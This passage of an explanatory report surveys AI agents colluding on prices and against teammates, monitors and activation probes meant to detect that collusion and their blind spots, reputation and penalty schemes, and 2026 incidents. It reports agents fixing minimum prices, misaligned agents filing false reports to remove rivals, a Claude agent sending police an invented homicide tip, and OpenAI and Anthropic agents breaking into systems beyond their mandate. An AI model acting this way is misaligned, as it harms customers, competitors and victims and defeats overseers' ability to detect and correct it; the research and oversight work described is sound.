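Fish and colleagues also reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage that advised against price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that they avoided price cuts partly to prevent a price war. In later tests, GPT-5.2 also kept prices above the competitive level.

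Anthropic reported a similar experiment in August 2026, with three to eight agents acting as sellers, each pursuing its own profit and paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public board of listings.

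Anthropic counts both versions as collusion. But matching prices alone are weak evidence, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price, close to cost, if they were competing fiercely. Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were.

### Agreement and parallel conduct

The two versions of Anthropic's game could lead to different results in an American court. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Messages in which sellers settle on a minimum price are strong evidence of an agreement. A seller that reads a public listing and decides alone to match it hasn't agreed to anything, even if its customers pay just as much. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) notes that competition law targets agreements between people and may not reach agents that settle on high prices without an agreement.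 *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term "algorithmic collusion" because of the legal meaning of "collusion".

US courts have started to apply the law to shared pricing software. On 29 July 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that the guests accuse the hotels of feeding confidential data on prices and occupancy into one pricing program and following its recommendations about 90% of the time. The court accepted that such a program can help competitors conspire without direct communication. It compared the program to a person who collects every company's confidential pricing strategy and tells each one what to charge. The court found the guests' allegations plausible, but it did not find that the hotels had broken the law.

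Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice also maintains that existing law applies in full to pricing algorithms. An official advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the output goes. In the third quarter of 2026, the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents. A federal court also let a group of states pursue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords.

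In all these cases, competitors used the same tool, which a court can treat as a link between them. Sellers whose separate agents only watch public prices have no such link. Using the same language model wouldn't obviously create one, because the model doesn't by itself pass one company's confidential data to another.

### Comparing prices with a competitive benchmark

Economists often measure how far prices have moved from competition towards monopoly with an index:

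(price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

The competitive price is the one at which no seller gains by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what the sellers would charge if one company owned them all. In the game that Calvano and colleagues used, a unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.92. If both sellers charge 1.81, the index is about 0.75. Outside a simulation, an investigator has to estimate costs and demand to calculate either price.

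An agent can have a high index without colluding. In Tran and Yu's experiments, a small language model had an index of 13 before any training. It charged so much that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit, and it ignored its competitor's prices.

Tran and Yu therefore test whether sellers would punish a price cut. They copy a running market, including every agent's memory and the random numbers that will influence its choices. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for one round, often by 10%, then compare the other seller's behaviour in the two markets. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one to 1.63. If the other also charges 1.63 in the next round, it has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1.

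Even a seller that only maximises its current profit would match between 29% and 44% of a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it exceeds this baseline and the rival doesn't profit from the cut.

| Sellers | Price index | Response to a price cut | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Small language model, untrained | 13.12 | 0.00 | Yes |
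| Same model, trained against a competitor that copied its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Same model, trained against a competitor that undercut it | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |

The two trained models charged almost the same price and earned the same profits, close to those of a cartel. Only the model trained against an undercutting competitor would have made a price cut unprofitable. That result was unreliable, since only four of nine such training runs produced sellers that punished cheating.

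The audit also casts doubt on some earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly from how one seller's price followed the other's, but prices also move together when sellers only maximise current profit. Tran and Yu prompted nine language-model agents to set prices, without training them. One agent, GPT-5.2 with Fish and colleagues' instructions, punished price cuts, but only two of its eight sessions resembled a cartel.

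Customers pay too much whether prices are high because sellers punish price cuts or because a seller misreads its market, but the remedy may differ. Sellers that rely on punishment might start competing if they could no longer see one another's prices, while a seller that misreads its market needs better instructions.

An audit also has to test agents as companies use them. Bichler and colleagues studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Language models that set a price every round after seeing the full price history, including competitors' prices, could keep prices high. Those that used a summary of their own profits to choose a range of prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level when they faced one another. An audit that inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this difference. Two sellers using UCB, a standard learning algorithm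 that isn't a language model, also stayed near the highest price allowed, with an index of 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the cost of the product.

Copying a market is harder if the investigator doesn't control the model. When Tran and Yu copied markets without forcing a price cut, models on their own machines gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls, while models they reached through OpenAI's service did so in 23% to 45%. This inconsistency adds noise but no bias, so an investigator would need more repetitions to detect the same response to a forced price cut.

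### Measuring what a coalition costs the group

Agents can also collude against colleagues they are supposed to help. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, simulated hospitals that transfer patients, programmers who divide up tasks, and office workers who schedule meetings. They measure collusion by regret, the gap between what agents could have achieved and what they did achieve:

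- Overall regret is the best possible total for the group minus the actual total.
- An agent's own regret is how much more it could have got by changing only its own choice.
- Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

Suppose four agents divide up delivery slots, and the best plan would give them 30 points in total. In one case, A and B secretly agree to tell C and D that the good slots are taken. In the other, all four simply plan badly.

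| | Points if A and B collude | Best each could have got alone | Points if all plan badly | Best each could have got alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | | 22 | |

Overall regret is 8 in both cases, so it can't distinguish collusion from incompetence, but coalition advantage can. If A and B collude, their average regret is 0 and the others' is 3, which gives an advantage of 3. If everyone plans badly, both pairs average 2 and the advantage is 0.

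An auditor needs to measure overall regret as well as coalition advantage, because coalition advantage misses colluders who accept losses to harm the group. Nakamura and colleagues told some hospital agents to lower the group's total no matter how much they lost themselves. Overall regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose to between 0.16 and 0.3 when the coalition included the agent in charge of shared resources. It was between 0.04 and 0.09 when similar coalitions pursued their own gain, about the same as without collusion.

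In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with runs in which all agents shared one public channel. Coalition advantage rose for 11 of 19 models when the agents had no instruction to collude, and for 15 of 19 when the researchers told them to maximise their joint reward. If the private channel had no effect, 11 or more models would still show an increase about a third of the time, so the first result is weak evidence that agents collude without instructions. An increase in 15 or more would happen only about 1% of the time.

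A language model that read the agents' messages often gave a different result. Without the instruction, it reported clearly more collusion for only 2 of the 19 models. Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would flag these agents, while one that checks only actions would miss the attempt.

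To use the measure, the auditor must already know who belongs to the coalition. Ten agents could form 1,013 different coalitions of two or more, and testing all of them would produce many false alarms. The auditor also has to know what the group is supposed to achieve. In a pricing game, a perfect cartel earns the highest possible total profit, so its overall regret would be zero if the total included only the sellers' profits. The measure would detect the harm only if the total also included the customers' losses.

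### Reading signals inside the models

Agents can sometimes coordinate without a monitor noticing. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that reading pricing agents' written reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) instead examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They train a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to score how closely an agent resembles a colluder.

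The training data came from 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents voted between two options. In one version of each scenario, two agents had a private channel and instructions to steer the vote towards a particular option while hiding their cooperation. In the other version, all four were honest. Rose and colleagues tried several ways of combining the four agents' scores. One took the highest score, and another subtracted the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

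The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across four models with publicly available weights, the best methods reached 1.00 on committee topics that the probe hadn't seen. They reached 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game in which two players secretly worked together.

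A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most colluding groups when false alarms are kept low. On six other kinds of task, including code review and news writing, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups for one of the models when the threshold was set to flag 1% of honest groups. If collusion is rare, many of the method's alarms would still be false.

The probes also did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one test, two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a length limit kept them from seeing enough of it to check. At least one agent approved the other's work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues can't tell whether the agents colluded deliberately or just used poor judgement.

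### Instructions and decisions

In Rose and colleagues' committees, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the instruction, without detecting whether the agent followed it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) tested this with 2,500 simulated committee discussions. In some of them, agents received the instruction to collude along with a note saying that they had decided to refuse.

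Rose and colleagues' method, retrained on the new discussions, couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing, because the probe had relied mostly on the instruction and the note about refusing.

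Scoring a discussion after the vote can also inflate a detector's results, because the detector can read the outcome. A rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it can't detect anything beforehand. Mohsin and Rahman recommend scoring every attempt at collusion before the vote, including those that fail.

Comparing probes with monitors that read the conversation can also mislead. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so a text monitor had almost no evidence to detect. A probe may outperform such a monitor only because the probe had access to the secret instruction.

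The following table shows how many attempts each detector caught before the vote, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 1% of the discussions without collusion.

| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes for the colluders' option | 0% |
| Best reader of the positions agents took in public | 5% |
| Rose and colleagues' probe | 7% |
| Better of two language models reading the conversation | 25% |
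| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers among the honest examples | 86% |

The 45% figure is the best evidence so far that a monitor can detect an agent's decision. To train that probe, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction and let each decide whether to join, so the instruction couldn't reveal who had joined. With the instruction removed, the probe still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, and more examples didn't improve that score.

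A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful when the monitor can't see them, for example if an attacker has slipped one into an agent's input. It may also detect goals that came from training. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to have a collusive goal that no instruction mentioned, and the 86% probe separated them from honestly trained agents with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its original threshold it flagged 21% of groups with honestly trained agents, so it would need a new threshold before anyone could use it.

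Rose and colleagues' paper doesn't respond to this critique, but they knew that their colluders' instructions might explain the results. They therefore also tested collusion without instructions, and they recommend that other researchers test both kinds. Mohsin and Rahman's own probe did no better than chance on another team's examples of uninstructed collusion. A simple word-based classifier reached 0.89 on the same examples because those agents discussed the collusion openly.

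Detecting price fixing with probes would be especially difficult. The monitor would need access to the internals of every seller's model, and competing companies have little reason to allow that. The pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments also had no instruction to collude, and probes have so far done worst in such cases. Tran and Yu's audit avoids both problems, since an investigator only has to run the agents, not work out why they keep prices high. But companies would still have to hand over their agents' software and instructions, or run the test themselves.

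## Reports by other agents, reputation and penalties

Companies may refuse to let investigators inspect their agents, but they can't hide everything those agents do to customers, suppliers and competitors. If those parties' agents report violations, a platform can learn of them without inspecting anyone's software. Such reports are useful only if agents notice dishonesty and report it truthfully.

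### Noticing a dishonest source

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take. It couldn't observe the world itself, so it relied on four scripted sources whose reports partly overlapped. One source lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could find out because the liar's reports eventually contradicted those of two honest sources.

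As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the score of a listener that knows who is lying. Anthropic concludes that all of its models understand that sources can have their own interests, but do not tend to act on this unless prompted.

More suspicion wouldn't always help, because an agent that distrusts everyone would catch more liars but also dismiss a lone witness with good evidence. In a second test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and combining these pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent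 with all the facts was almost always right.

Agents that notice a violation may also say nothing to the violator. Ozer and colleagues gave 140 teams a cheating teammate. Of the 420 other agents, 332 read the cheater's message, but agents in only nine teams posted anything in the chat. Any disapproval appeared in the final report to the user, too late to warn teammates against copying the cheat.

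Reporting can also conflict with an agent's duty of confidentiality. *Whistleblowing and the machine*, a 2026 position paper, argues that agents should be able to break that duty to protect the public, and that the platforms they share with people should allow it. Otherwise, an agent that found its principal fixing prices would have to keep it secret.

### False reports against competitors

A platform that acts on reports also gives agents a way to get rid of competitors. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied this in three simulated environments.

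| Environment | What agents do | What they earn | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Each advertises a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots | Two answer the same request | A point if most of five simulated users prefer their answer | OpenAI's policies and terms of use |
| Fishery | All fish in one lake | The fish they catch | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

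Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. In every round, agents could report others for breaking the rules and give a reason. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing after that.

Half of the agents were misaligned, meaning they behaved in ways a responsible developer wouldn't want. In one version, Ye and Steinhardt produced these agents by training a language model on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reporting. The other half ran the same model trained on good advice and secure code. In three other versions, Ye and Steinhardt gave the misaligned agents instructions instead of this harmful training. They told the agents to win at all costs in one version, hinted that the agents could use the rules to eliminate competitors in another, and explicitly told them to file reports for that purpose in the third.

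At first, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. In the social media and chatbot environments, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports, and the platform removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. Some stated their motive openly, including one that reported a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

In the fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. An advertiser benefits from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. A fisher benefits most from the removal of those who overfish, because they use up the stock it depends on. Agents instructed to win at all costs didn't make this distinction, and they filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

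A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved much like the first after the same training. The number of competitors did not significantly affect the rate of false reports. In the chatbot environment, the instructions may have contributed to false reporting. Agents had initially overlooked obvious violations, so Ye and Steinhardt reminded all of them to consider both their place on the leaderboard and whether to report their last opponent. A misaligned agent might have taken this as a hint to file a false report. The social media agents received no such reminder and still filed false reports.

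### Five ways to respond to a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five rules for responding to reports:

1. **Remove on any report.** The platform believes every accusation.
2. **Check first.** A small language model reads the rules, the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reason for the report. The platform removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. This stops many false reports, but every report costs a check, and a liar can try again in the next round.
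3. **Also remove rejected reporters.** If the check doesn't confirm the report, the platform removes the agent that filed it. This deters lying, but an honest agent that makes one mistake suffers the same penalty as a habitual liar.
4. **Weight reports by reputation.** Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. The platform runs a check only when the score reaches a threshold. It then updates the reputation of everyone who contributed and resets the score to zero.
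5. **Escalate the loss.** This works like the reputation system, but a false report lowers a reputation more than a valid one raises it, and each further false report costs more than the last.

With equal weights, an agent that has filed *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. The threshold for a check is also 2/3, so a single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. The constants 2 and 3 have the same effect as if every agent had already filed two valid reports and one false one, which keeps a single early report from deciding an agent's reputation.

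If false reports count threefold, *f* becomes 3*f*. With escalation as well, the first false report counts 3, the second 6, the third 9, and so on. For an agent with one valid report and two false ones, the three formulas give:

| How false reports count | Calculation | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | (2 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 2) | 0.50 |
| Threefold | (2 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 6) | 0.30 |
| Threefold and escalating | (2 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 3 + 6) | 0.23 |

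None of these reputations is high enough for one report to trigger a check. A check requires two reports from agents with this record under equal weights, and three under either of the stricter formulas.

The differences grow over time, because an agent can offset false reports with valid ones. Suppose an agent files 300 reports and wants to keep its reputation at 2/3 or higher. If false and valid reports have equal weight, 100 can be false. If false reports count three times as much, 42 can be false, and with escalation only nine can.

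But escalation also penalises honest agents that file many reports. Suppose the platform rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports because either the agent or the checking model made a mistake. Under escalation, the agent's reputation falls to 0.80 after 40 reports, 0.44 after 300 and 0.20 after 1,000, although the agent is no less reliable. With equal weights, its reputation would settle near 0.95. A simulation of 15 rounds is probably too short to reveal this problem. A platform that used the formula for years would need to let old mistakes expire.

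### How well the five rules worked

Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule by how many violators it removed for a given share of wrongful removals, compared with removing agents at random. Random removal scores 1, and higher scores are better. The table covers the agents that misbehaved because of unrelated training and those explicitly told to abuse reports.

| Response to a report | Social media, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishery, trained | Social media, instructed | Chatbots, instructed | Fishery, instructed |
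|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Also remove rejected reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Weight by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Escalate the loss | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Escalation ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent. It needed fewer checks than the second rule in eight of them.

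Removing agents whose reports were rejected was the best rule in five combinations, all with agents that had a hint or an instruction to abuse reports. Such agents file so many false reports that the rule quickly removes them. But this rule also had the worst result, 0.72, where removing agents at random would have done better. It removed honest agents whenever they made a mistake or the checking model wrongly rejected a report. Escalation is therefore safer for a platform that doesn't know what kind of agents to expect.

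Small differences between the scores may be due to chance. Ye and Steinhardt averaged the main results over eight repetitions. When they reran the escalating version with four repetitions, its score for social media with trained agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76. That difference is larger than the difference between the two reputation systems' scores in the same setting.

Escalation also leaves some false accusers in place, because a false report only reduces the reporter's influence. An agent is removed only if another agent reports it and the check confirms a violation. An agent with a ruined reputation could also rejoin under a new name and start again at 0.67, though the simulations didn't allow this.

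The simulated populations were simpler than a real market. Half the agents were well behaved from the start and half were misaligned, whereas many real agents would fall in between. The scoring was also coarse, because an agent that broke one rule in one round counted as a violator for the whole simulation. Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could try to deceive the checking model. Every rule except the first relies on that model, so no reputation formula would prevent such an attack.

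### Punishing those who don't punish

Many violations could also go unreported because reports were voluntary. Reporting takes effort and can provoke retaliation, so each agent may leave it to others, just as each buyer in a large market might leave a boycott to other buyers.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested whether punishment by other agents could limit defection in a 1986 computer model. Each of twenty simulated agents could defect, which gained it 3 points and took 1 from every other agent. Any agent that saw a defection could give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. The strategies of successful agents spread, and those of unsuccessful ones died out. Agents that punished lost points that others kept, so punishment tended to disappear and defection took over.

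Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. Agents could also punish anyone who had seen a defection and not punished it. This lowered the payoffs of the punisher and the punished agent by the same amounts as punishing a defector did. In all five runs, defection became rare.

Each of Axelrod's runs covered only 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, repeated his experiment 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Like Axelrod, they found the norm almost always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When nobody defects, an agent that has stopped punishing does as well as the others, so the willingness to punish can fade by chance. The next agent to defect then goes unpunished, and other agents start defecting too.

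Raising the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10 made the norm more stable, because defections became more common and so agents that failed to punish them got caught. But the norm soon collapsed when Galan and Izquierdo cut to a tenth both what an agent loses by punishing a non-punisher and what the non-punisher loses. They consider these values more realistic, since people who grumble at a latecomer rarely grumble as much at colleagues who stayed silent.

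Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's results. It also found that the norm can last even if agents' readiness to punish defectors isn't linked to their readiness to punish non-punishers. In Axelrod's model the two are equal, and Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm would be unlikely to last without that link.

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) describes a version of the game played by seven GPT-4 agents. The instructions assigned each agent a level of boldness and vengefulness. Each agent could take a test honestly, for about 50 points, or cheat and get about 30 more. The scores showed who had cheated. In the discussion afterwards, any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another.

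When both levels were high, the results varied widely across ten runs. In some runs, no agent punished another. In two others, almost every agent cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished for disrupting order. This reverses Axelrod's metanorm, because the punishment protected cheating instead of discouraging it. A platform that rewards agents for punishing one another could also strengthen a harmful custom if most of its agents already follow it.

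The experiment is weak evidence of how agents behave unprompted, because the researchers told the agents how vengeful to be. Anagnou and Salge add that human-like patterns of punishment are less surprising in models trained on human text.

Agents can also refuse to help those with a bad reputation, which *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes as the main alternative to punishments that use up the punisher's own resources. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies agents that spread reputations through gossip in ordinary language, which can include circumstances that a numerical score leaves out. For example, a caterer's late delivery might matter less if other agents hear that a flood caused it. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), such gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents if each reads the others' messages before it decides how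 to act. But gossip can be as dishonest as a formal report, and agents that can't tell which source is lying would shun the wrong partners.

### Automatic penalties

A platform can also impose penalties without waiting for a report. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) simulated up to 100 learning agents that request shares of a common resource, such as electricity or computing power. A monitor checks for warning signs such as growing inequality or suspiciously similar behaviour.

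For each sign, the monitor keeps a running total. At every step, it adds the amount by which the reading exceeds the usual level plus a margin, or subtracts the shortfall, but the total never falls below zero. Suppose inequality is usually 0.10, the margin is 0.05 and the alarm goes off at a total of 0.50. A reading of 0.25 adds 0.10, so five such readings in a row set off the alarm. A single reading of 0.40 adds 0.25, which five readings of 0.10 then cancel.

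After an alarm, the monitor identifies the agents that contributed most to the problem and responds in stages:

1. It deducts points from their rewards for 25 steps.
2. If an agent has received two penalties within 100 seconds, the monitor installs software that blocks the forbidden actions.
3. If it suspects collusion, it weakens the communication links between the agents involved.

Three separate alarms within 300 seconds freeze the agents' learning and alert a human operator.

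In one run, four agents formed a cartel, and each repeatedly requested more than 80% of the resource. The monitor raised the alarm at step 137 and began deducting points at step 146. The deductions cut the cartel's average gain per step from 10.4 to 3.1. The monitor also weakened a communication link, and the cartel had broken up by about step 190.

Across all simulations, violations occurred in 48% of steps without the monitor and 7% with it. The monitor typically detected collusion within nine steps, and its false positive rate was 4.7%. But when 5% of the agents requested the maximum regardless of penalties, violations occurred in 19% of steps, compared with 6% when every agent learned from its rewards.

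Deducting points works in this simulation because the agents learn to maximise the points that the monitor controls. A language model that sells catering normally has no such score, and its training is already over. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore suggests deducting points from learning algorithms and restricting what language-model agents may do.

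### Warnings, restrictions and exclusion

Even repeated penalties may have no effect on a language model. In one study in the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. After half of all sanctions, the sanctioned agent committed another crime within an hour of game time. Anchor had been instructed to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict. Changing those instructions would probably have done more to stop the crimes than another sanction.

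Penalties can still limit the damage. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents edit, combines deterrence with containment. Its sanctions start small, an idea taken from Ostrom's work on shared resources. The table applies the distinction between deterrence and containment to agents that trade.

| Penalty | Agent or operator that responds to penalties | Agent and operator that don't |
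|---|---|---|
| Warning | Learns of the violation and can correct it | No effect |
| Limit on the number of actions or partners | Loses some income and has a reason to comply | Does less damage |
| Temporary suspension | Loses all income for a time | Does no damage until it returns |
| Ban | Loses all future income | Does no more damage under that identity |

The right penalty also depends on how certain the platform is that the agent broke a rule. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* describes a soft form of exclusion, in which an agent can still trade but only with a limited set of partners and under closer scrutiny. Penalties can increase if the agent offends again or the evidence becomes stronger. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues for restrictions proportionate to demonstrated harm instead of blanket bans on AI agents.

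A penalty for a profit-seeking agent only has to be large enough to remove the gain from cheating. Suppose an agent earns 4 from each honest trade and can gain an extra 6 by cheating, and the platform catches 90% of cheats. A two-trade suspension takes away 8 in earnings, so the expected loss from cheating is 7.2, which is enough to deter a selfish agent. A permanent ban would deter it too, but a compliant agent that expected 20 more trades would lose 80 from a wrongful ban, compared with 8 from a wrongful suspension. Ye and Steinhardt, whose platform could only remove agents, mention that milder penalties reduce the harm from mistakes but weaken the incentive to comply.

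A platform can also take away only the right that an agent misused. *PerMIT* (2026), a system for protecting stored information that agents share, lets users reject entries they consider unsafe. A user who repeatedly rejects entries without good reason temporarily loses the right to reject, but can still endorse entries and use the system as before. Similarly, a trading platform could stop a false accuser from filing reports but let it continue to trade. Honest agents would then lose much less for a mistaken report than they did under the rule that removed them.

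### Appeals and returning after a penalty

An appeal acts as a second check, so it will clear most wrongly accused agents only if the reviewer doesn't share the monitor's errors, for instance because it has new evidence. To appeal, the agent or its operator has to know what the accusation was. The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations saw only a list of banned agents, not who had reported them or which reports a check had confirmed. Banned agents also had no way to return. More detail would help an innocent agent defend itself, but naming the reporter could lead to retaliation, so a platform might disclose the evidence and withhold the name.

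Appeals need a deadline as well. When users of PerMIT dispute a stored entry, the system can suspend it until a panel decides whether to demote or reinstate it. If too few panel members respond in time, the entry stays suspended. This is a sensible precaution for information that may be dangerous, but under the same rule, an agent whose appeal went unanswered would in effect be banned, even if its principal depended on it for income. The platform could instead let the agent make small trades under supervision until someone reviews the case.

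*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents report violations and that a violator's trading partners restrict their dealings with it only after someone has verified the report. The restrictions would match the seriousness of the violation and end once the violator had put it right. The proposal leaves open whether disapproval from other agents changes how an agent behaves.

A waiting period alone may achieve little if the agent did break the rule. A person may use a suspension to reconsider, but an agent that returns with the same model, instructions and notes will probably do the same thing again. Before readmitting the agent, the platform could ask what has changed and test it in the situation where it broke the rule. Usually only the operator can make the necessary change, so the platform has to know who the operator is.

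## Tracing a violation to an agent and to someone who answers for it

Before a platform can demand payment, suspend an agent or hear an appeal, it needs to know which agent acted, what it did, under whose authority and within what limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that investigators need to identify both the system that caused harm and the person or organisation it was acting for. Thousands of copies of one model may be running at the same time, so the model's name isn't enough to identify the copy that acted. Investigators also need to know what instructions and tools that copy had when it acted.

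On 18 July 2026, an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running the agent itself and had told it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the agent from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website didn't describe the killer.

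It is debatable whether a false tip is "destructive", so the agent may not have exceeded its principal's limits. But it still broke the rule against inventing evidence, which the police depend on. Investigators therefore have to check more than the limits an agent's principal set.

### How violations came to light in 2026

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had the tip in their records, but it had been marked as spam and they learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

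A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent broke into the portal and retrieved some from it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

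Along with these dates, the table includes when Anthropic discovered the tip, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and when it notified the police, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 19 June, Australian time | 18 July |
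| Developer finds it in its own records | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Developer notifies the victim | 10 September | 7 October |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

Most of the delay came before anyone at the companies noticed the violations. A legal duty to notify victims within three days of discovery would have shortened the delay by about 26 days in the Medicare case and six in Philadelphia. To shorten it further, the companies would have had to read their records sooner.

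Neither victim raised the alarm. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

Anthropic had a similar experience with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system in January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the case because it left out some of the relevant runs. Staff found those runs in August, seven months after the incident, while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and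 Claude reviewed these and found no further incidents of similar severity.

Notifying the victim doesn't guarantee a quick response either. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox that was checked once a day. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the breach and admits that it should have responded better.

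These delays probably understate the problem, because they come only from violations that a developer found and disclosed. The cases were also unusually easy to trace once someone had read the records, because in each one a single company, either OpenAI or Anthropic, had developed the model, set its task and was running it. When a customer's agent breaks a rule, those roles may belong to three different companies, and each may hold only part of the record.

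### One purchase, from credential to dispute

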